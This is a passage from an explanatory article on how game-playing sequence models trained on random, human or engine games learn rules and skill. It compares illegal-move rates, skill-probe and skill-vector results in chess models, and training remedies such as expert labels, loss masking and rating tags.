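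A failure here can be an illegal move or a wrong prediction that the game has ended. The human-trained model's failure rate, which rises from 11% to 50% when games start with 60 random moves, includes both. The study also reports illegal moves separately, and those results are quite different. The last column below divides the share of games with an illegal move by the average number of turns per game, counting each player's turn separately and excluding the opening moves that the experimenters supplied.

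| Training games | All failures | Illegal moves only | Average length in turns | Illegal moves per 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95% | 61% | 79 | 7.7 |
| 500,000 human | 82% | 72% | 65 | 11.1 |
| 2 million random | 85% | 30% | 93 | 3.2 |
| 8 million by chess engines | 15% | 12% | 52 | 2.3 |
| 10 million random | 67% | 9% | 107 | 0.9 |
| 16 million human | 11% | 5% | 50 | 1.0 |

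When each was trained on 500,000 games, the model trained on random games made fewer illegal moves than the model trained on human games, both per game and per turn. With 10 million random games for one model and 16 million human games for the other, the two made illegal moves at about the same rate per turn. The model trained on human games made fewer per game because its games were half as long. It had learned to play good moves, so it probably checkmated its random opponent quickly.

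Illegal moves and false endings do not add up to the total number of failures, and the study does not explain why. The model trained on 10 million random games failed in 67% of games, with illegal moves accounting for 9% of games and false endings for 16%, which leaves 42% unexplained. The breakdown may leave out failures after move 150. No training game went past that point, and many of the models became extremely unreliable beyond it. The unexplained share is also largest for the models whose games ran longest. If this explanation is right, much of the 67% has little to do with how well the model learned the rules.

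Another version of the human-trained model supports this reading. Balogh and Jelasity kept the positions from the 16 million human games but trained the model to give equal probability to every legal move instead of predicting the human's move. The average game against the random opponent grew from 50 turns to 132, and the failure rate rose from 11% to 91%, but the rate of illegal moves stayed at about 1.1 per 1,000 turns. The first model seems to have failed less often mostly because training on human moves made its games shorter.

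Chess is also more complicated than Othello, and 10 million random games may be too few. The rate of illegal moves was still falling quickly as the random datasets grew, from 7.7 to 3.2 to 0.9 per 1,000 turns. In Othello, models trained on 2 million random games made many errors, but models trained on the full dataset made almost none.

### Opponents that look for mistakes

The strongest opponent in the chess study searched for the model's weaknesses, which a random opponent finds only by accident. Before each turn, it tried every legal move and played the one that led the model to assign the highest probability to a single illegal reply. It caused a failure in 97% of games against the model trained on 10 million random games, and in just under 40% against the one trained on 16 million human games. The failure rate for the model trained on human games rose to 86% when the game began with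 60 random moves.

An opponent that always played the move the model rated least likely, as in the harsher detour test, did much worse. It succeeded in 52% of games against the random-trained model and about 7% against the human-trained one, which is less than the random opponent managed. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that very unlikely moves are all more or less random to the model. Surviving such detours is therefore weak evidence that a model has fully learned the rules.

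They attribute the human-trained model's low failure rate to its concentration on a few good moves, which keep the game close to familiar positions. This would also help explain why chess and Othello gave such different results. The detours in the Othello test replaced the model's own moves, whereas those in the chess test came only from the opponent, so the model still chose half the moves and could steer the game back towards familiar positions. When the chess games opened with sixty random moves by both sides, the model lost that protection at the start and failed much more often.

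The openings favoured the human-trained model too. Each test game began with ten moves from the tested model's training data, so the human-trained model started from human openings and the random-trained model from random ones. The study did not test the random-trained model from human openings, so it is unclear whether that model, like the human-trained one, has trouble with the kind of position it seldom saw in training.

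Records of human games can also teach a model to stop too early. About 70% of the 16 million human games ended before the rules required it, usually because a player blundered and resigned. When the human-trained model chose the moves for both sides, with any illegal move by White corrected, it failed in 29% of games, mostly by predicting that the game was over when it wasn't. Resignations can't be the whole cause, because the model trained on engine games, which contained no resignations, made the same mistake in 14% of games. But a designer who wants a model to play on in bad positions has good reason to remove resignations from the data.

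### Legal moves and good moves

Li and colleagues point out that they did not train their model to win. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) explains that a model trained on random legal moves learns to give every legal move the same probability. Those probabilities are correct for the training data, but choosing moves by them is a terrible way to play.

In the counter game, a model that learned perfectly from random play would take one, two or three counters with equal probability but never try to take three from a pile of two, so it would pass any detour test. To beat an expert from 21, it would have to pick the winning move by chance six times in a row, which happens once in 729 games. A model with the false rule "take three, except on the first move" would win every such game if it moved first. Against a random opponent, it would eventually face a pile of one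 or two and try an illegal move. The first model would therefore do better on a test of legal play, and the second would do better in a match against an expert.

The same trade-off appears in Manhattan. The random-walk model copes with detours, but Beckmann and colleagues found that it wanders, overshoots its destination and loops back. In their test on random pairs of intersections, it made an illegal turn in only 8.5% of rides but failed to reach the destination in 19%, so many of its failures involved no illegal turn.

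They also found that adjusting a single direction in the model's internal activity could shift its routes between extreme wandering and nearly the shortest path. A model that learned from random data can therefore behave well after a fairly small change. A board game is a harder case because a list of random Othello moves doesn't show what either player should be aiming for, whereas every random walk in Manhattan was labelled with its destination.

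Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, used simple probes to separate legal from illegal moves in an Othello model's internal activity. The probes could also identify whether an illegal move used an occupied square, failed to trap a disc or came from the wrong player. This evidence about rules doesn't show which of several legal moves is best.

In some games, a model can score well on legality without learning anything. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A model that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The ordinary game has six rows, but all seven columns are open for much of it, so a detour test of legality would show very little about a Connect Four model. To be informative, the test would have to use a solver to check whether each reply keeps the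 win or the draw.

The comparisons in this section mostly change the positions and the labels together. The random datasets contain many positions that experts avoid, as the remedy requires, but the labels are random moves. A closer test of the remedy would keep the 20 million random Othello games and have a strong program choose a new label for each position. A second model would train on the same number of positions from games between strong players, labelled by the same program. Both models would then play through detours, and the score would measure whether each reply is legal and how much advantage it loses.

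## When the model can see the weak moves

A model that reads the whole move list receives the weak moves as input, even if a strong program supplies every label. Those moves are evidence about who is playing. If the labels are instead the moves people played, a model can use this evidence to predict those labels more accurately, but it then plays worse, because after a blunder it predicts what a weak player would do next.

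### A blunder as evidence

Suppose that 90% of the players in a dataset are strong and blunder on 2% of their moves. The other 10% are weak and blunder on 30%. Before a player has moved, the chance that the first move is a blunder is $0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.3$, or 4.8%. Now the player blunders. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{weak}\mid\text{blunder}) = \frac{0.1\times 0.3}{0.1\times 0.3 + 0.9\times 0.02} = 0.625$$

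and the chance that the next move is also a blunder is

$$0.625\times 0.3 + 0.375\times 0.02 = 0.195$$

One blunder has quadrupled the predicted risk of another, and a second would raise that risk to 29%. Sound moves lower it slowly because weak players also make many of them. After one blunder, the risk takes about eight sound moves in a row to return to its original 4.8%.

These predictions are correct for the dataset and cause trouble only when the model uses them to choose its own moves. A model that always plays the most likely move can still choose a good one when the risk of a blunder is 19.5%, if that risk is spread over many bad moves. But in some positions, one bad move is a trap. Suppose strong players fall into it 5% of the time and weak players 80%, and all the players who avoid it find the right move. The model gives the trap a probability of 12.5% if it knows nothing about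 the player, and 52% if the player has already blundered once. Its top choice therefore changes from the right move to the trap, although the position is the same.

The opponent's blunders can have a similar effect, since chess websites usually pair players of similar strength.

When a designer inserts random moves, one random move helps predict whether the next will be random only if the rate of random moves varies between games. It then suggests that the game has a high rate. If the six rates in the Connect Four data of Razlighi and colleagues are equally likely, one recognisable random move raises the chance that the same player's next move is random from 20% to 35%. This did no harm there because the model was given only the current board, not the earlier moves.

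Now suppose that every label is an expert's move, whoever was playing. The blunder still raises the chance that the player is weak to 62.5%, but the label is the best move for both types, so the predicted chance of a blunder is zero. If $h$ is the move list, $s(h)$ the position it leads to and $\pi^*$ the expert's policy, the correct prediction is

$$P(a\mid h) = \pi^*(a\mid s(h))$$

The model needs the move list only to work out the position. A real network may not learn this perfectly, but its training no longer rewards it for estimating the player's skill.

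### Karvonen's chess model

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, looked for such an estimate in networks trained on human games. He trained one network with 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and another with 16 layers and 50 million. Both read 16 million Lichess games as text and learned to predict the next character. They received no rules and no board, but at least 99.6% of their moves were legal. They weren't just repeating recorded games, since every game in a sample of 100 had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

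To test whether the networks represented player skill, Karvonen trained a probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050, using a network's internal activity between turns 25 and 35. The probe was right 90.5% of the time for the larger network, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network of the same size.

He then changed the estimate using a "skill vector", which is the network's average internal activity over 2,000 games by strong players minus its average over 2,000 games by weak players. Adding the vector during play should push the network towards a strong player's moves, and subtracting it should push the network towards a weak player's. The opponent was Stockfish at its lowest level, rated about 1300. Each figure below comes from 5,000 games and counts a draw as half a win.

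| Network and opening | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The larger network did 53 points worse after random openings, and adding the skill vector recovered half of that loss. The same vector added less than three points after normal openings, so it can't simply be improving the network's chess in general. The result fits the Bayesian account well, since the network predicts weak play after 20 random moves even though it can play better.

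Karvonen also ran the skill probe on 4,000 games with random openings, and it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the probe could output only two labels and no human game looks like these. The table shows results for the vector at the best settings he found, which may slightly overstate its effect. Unfamiliar positions are one likely cause of the half of the loss that the vector didn't recover.

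### Weak moves from a model that knows better

Maia-2, a chess model that predicts human moves, receives the current board and a rating category for each player, so researchers can change the stated skill without changing the position. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher ones. They trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating, so the model still contained this information when it blundered.

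They then retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal activity into a move, using the best move as the label at every rating. On new positions of the same kind, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8% at ratings below 1200, but only from 89.4% to 91.2% at ratings from 1800 to 1999. Training the layer on the highest rating alone still raised the lowest group's share to 80.0%.

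This supports Karvonen's conclusion and is a small test of expert labels that don't depend on apparent skill. But Jiao and colleagues trained a separate final layer for each of 71 concepts, and a layer lost most of its benefit on positions about other concepts. They did not produce one model that played well at every stated rating.

Language models outside chess show a related effect. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models look up numbers and keep a running total over many turns. When the researchers replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones, it made more mistakes at turn 100, and larger models had the same problem. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

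In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of mistakes from that of a longer history in text-based household tasks. They inserted failed actions that left the state and the number of remaining moves unchanged. One failed action lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 points. Harmless text of the same length also lowered it, but across all settings, failed actions lowered it by a modest 1.9 to 3.8 points more.

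A visible mistake can also be useful. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents that had recovered from one error went on to recover from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of errors of a different type. This is a correlation, and an agent that was already good at fixing one type of error would produce the same pattern without learning anything from the first error.

### Outplaying the players in the data

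A model trained on weak players' moves can play better than any of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained 50-million-parameter networks on Lichess games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. These networks, like Karvonen's, read the moves as text.

The improvement depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how closely a model's choices follow its predicted probabilities. If the model gives move $i$ a probability of $p_i$, then at temperature $\tau$ it usually plays that move with probability

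$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At $\tau = 1$, the model plays each move with the probability it assigns to that move. As $\tau$ approaches zero, it almost always plays the most likely move.

Suppose half the players find the best move in a position and the rest divide evenly among five mistakes. A model that has learned these frequencies plays the best move 50% of the time at a temperature of 1, 83% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.25. Low temperature works like a majority vote, in which the players' different mistakes lose to the move they agree on. But if 60% of players make the *same* mistake and 40% find the best move, the model plays the best move only 31% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and that share approaches zero as the temperature drops further.

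In theory, a perfect copy of the mixture can't beat the best player in it at a temperature of 1, because its average result equals the players' average result. But at a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500. For the 1000 network, lowering the temperature from 1 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. The gains were concentrated in a few positions, which makes sense if most games between weak players are decided by a few blunders.

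The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that this was because its data contained too little variety. In common positions, the players in the 1500 dataset did choose a narrower range of moves than those in the weaker datasets. But this measurement covered only positions with more than 100 recorded moves, so it left out most of the middle game.

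Network size is another possible explanation, since all three networks ended up near the same rating. Karvonen's larger network had the same number of parameters and learned from games with an average rating of 1690. It scored about 70% against an opponent rated around 1300, which corresponds to a rating of roughly 1450. The two rating scales differ, so this comparison is loose, but both studies may have reached the limit of what a small network can do with a list of moves.

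Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the voting idea on invented facts, which let them control the errors. A model trained on data from 100 simulated experts, who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes, answered more than 80% of questions correctly. When experts share misconceptions, voting no longer works reliably, and the model needs data in which they write mostly about what they know. Chess offers less of this help because players can choose familiar openings but can't skip a turn when they don't understand the position.

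Low temperature doesn't remove the effect of earlier blunders either. The theory in *Transcendence* gives every player an equal vote in every position. A model that reads the move list gives more weight to players who would plausibly have made the moves so far, and after a blunder, weak players may have most of the weight. In the trap example, one blunder reversed the majority.

### Choosing moves as if the next ones will be weak

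To try to get strong play from mixed data, a designer can include the result in each game record and ask the model for moves from games that ended in a win. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, describe how the model may then avoid a good move because the players in its data usually failed to follow it up. They call this *predictor-policy incoherence*.

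In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Choosing three diamonds always wins. Choosing a heart first wins half the time, whatever comes later, and every other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, a first diamond leads to a win only a quarter of the time, so two thirds of the winners began with a heart. A model that copies the winners therefore begins with a heart two thirds of the time. But whenever it begins with a diamond, it plays two more and wins, because every winner who began with a diamond did the same.

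Retraining on the model's own winning games corrects this. In those games, a first diamond always wins and a first heart wins half the time, so the odds in favour of a diamond double with each round. The chance of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that in finite games of this general kind, repeating the process leads to optimal play, provided every move has a nonzero probability before retraining begins.

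They tested the idea in tic-tac-toe with a small network trained on all 255,168 possible games, a set that doesn't favor good play. They asked the network for winning play against a random opponent, recorded 10,000 games in which the network moved first, trained it on those games, and repeated the process. The scores count a win as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Training | Asked to win, moving first | Asked to win, moving second | Not asked, moving first | Not asked, moving second |
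|---|---|---|---|---|
| All possible games | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| After one retraining | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| After two | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

Most of the gain came from the first retraining. A perfect player never loses at tic-tac-toe, so a score of 0.83 against random moves leaves a lot of room for improvement. It is unclear how much of the gain came from removing the incoherence. The study measured the incoherence directly, as the gap between the network's predictions with and without the request to win. For the first player, the gap fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This doesn't contradict the proof, which guarantees that the gap will vanish only after many rounds, but the network may have improved because its new games were better than the old ones.

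The same paper describes a related problem with a model's own past actions. In one test, the training data showed experts opening a padlock with a code they knew, and part of the code changed every game. A model trained on this data could only guess that part, but it predicted success after each guess because the experts' choices had always been right. Retraining the model on its own attempts cut the measured error in these predictions from 1.39 to 0.18. Something similar happens when a chess model makes a mistake and then predicts the moves of a weak player who would make that mistake.

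A solver's labels avoid the three-card problem because the solver assumes perfect play from then on. That assumption can be too optimistic for a weak model. If a move needs ten accurate replies to work, the model may not find them.

### Four remedies and their costs

In the first Bayesian example, the chance of a second blunder depends on what the model sees and which moves it learns to copy:

| Training setup | Predicted chance of a blunder after one blunder |
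|---|---|
| Move list, players' moves as labels | 19.5% |
| Board only, players' moves as labels | 4.8% to 19.5% |
| Move list, expert labels throughout | 0% |
| Move list, no loss on blunders | 0% |
| Move list, players' moves as labels, tagged "strong" | 2% |

Board-only input hides how the game reached a position, but the position itself may reveal an earlier blunder. If White has lost a queen for nothing by move ten, the players are probably weak. The prediction falls to 4.8% only if the blunder has left no trace, so board input is a complete remedy only when the labels come from an expert. In chess, the model loses little information beyond the record of repeated positions. It loses more in tasks where the current view doesn't show everything that matters. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) points out that clearing an agent's history after a failed action also removes the explanation of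 what went wrong. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports that agents in one experiment repeated a failed call most often when the failed step had been deleted, and that deleting it didn't increase the number of tasks they completed.

Using expert labels throughout addresses the cause directly. The model's input still includes the weak moves, but the right answer no longer depends on who made them. This requires an expert's answer for every labelled position, which takes little computing with a Connect Four solver but far more for a large chess dataset like that of Ruoss and colleagues.

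The designer also has to separate the move played from the move to copy, because an ordinary language model learns to predict the same text that it reads. If a move takes several characters, the designer can't train the model to predict the second character of the expert's move after it has read the first character of the played move. The designer can avoid this by representing each move with a single symbol or building a separate training example for each labelled position.

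Developers of language-model agents already build examples like this. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) inserts a wrong but permitted action and its result into the history and keeps the expert's next action as the label. *ReTerm* (2026) lets a student model fail at a command-line task, has a teacher continue from there, and trains only on the teacher's part. Training on recovery seems to add something that training to avoid mistakes can't. In *PivotOPD* (2026), it raised the recovery rate by 26.9% over a version trained only to avoid them.

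**Masking the loss** leaves the weak moves in the input but gives no penalty for failing to predict them. With $m_t = 1$ for a move worth copying and $m_t = 0$ for a weak one, training minimises

$$-\sum_t m_t \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

Masking the weak moves needs no new labels if the designer inserted them and knows where they are. In human games, somebody has to find the blunders first, and an engine that can find them could usually supply the right moves as well. Masking also wastes positions. If one player is weak throughout, the model learns nothing from that player's turns.

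Experimental results differ on how much masking helps. In *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on runs in which a teacher model had marked and corrected the mistakes. Masking raised the average score only from 0.665 to 0.672. It helped on shopping and science tasks but lowered the score on familiar household tasks from 0.816 to 0.716.

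Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found masking unnecessary for artificial maths problems. They inserted wrong steps into the solutions, each followed immediately by a marker that retracted it. At the highest error rate, where each correct step had a 50% chance of a wrong one before it, accuracy averaged 97.5% without masking and 97.7% with it. Training on the same amount of error-free text gave 91.8%. This is good evidence that visible mistakes can help, but these mistakes were marked and immediately corrected, whereas a blunder in a game has no marker and the player can't take it back.

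**Skill tags** put the players' ratings into the input, so the designer can ask for a strong player's move. In the example, a player known to be strong has a 2% chance of blundering next, whatever happened before. Tags are easy to add when the data already include ratings, and they let one model play at many levels, which is useful for teaching. But a tag can't supply good moves that the data lack. After 20 random moves, the designer would be asking for a strong player's reply in a position that strong players almost never reach. The training data may have no examples of this, and the model could follow either the tag or the evidence of the earlier moves.
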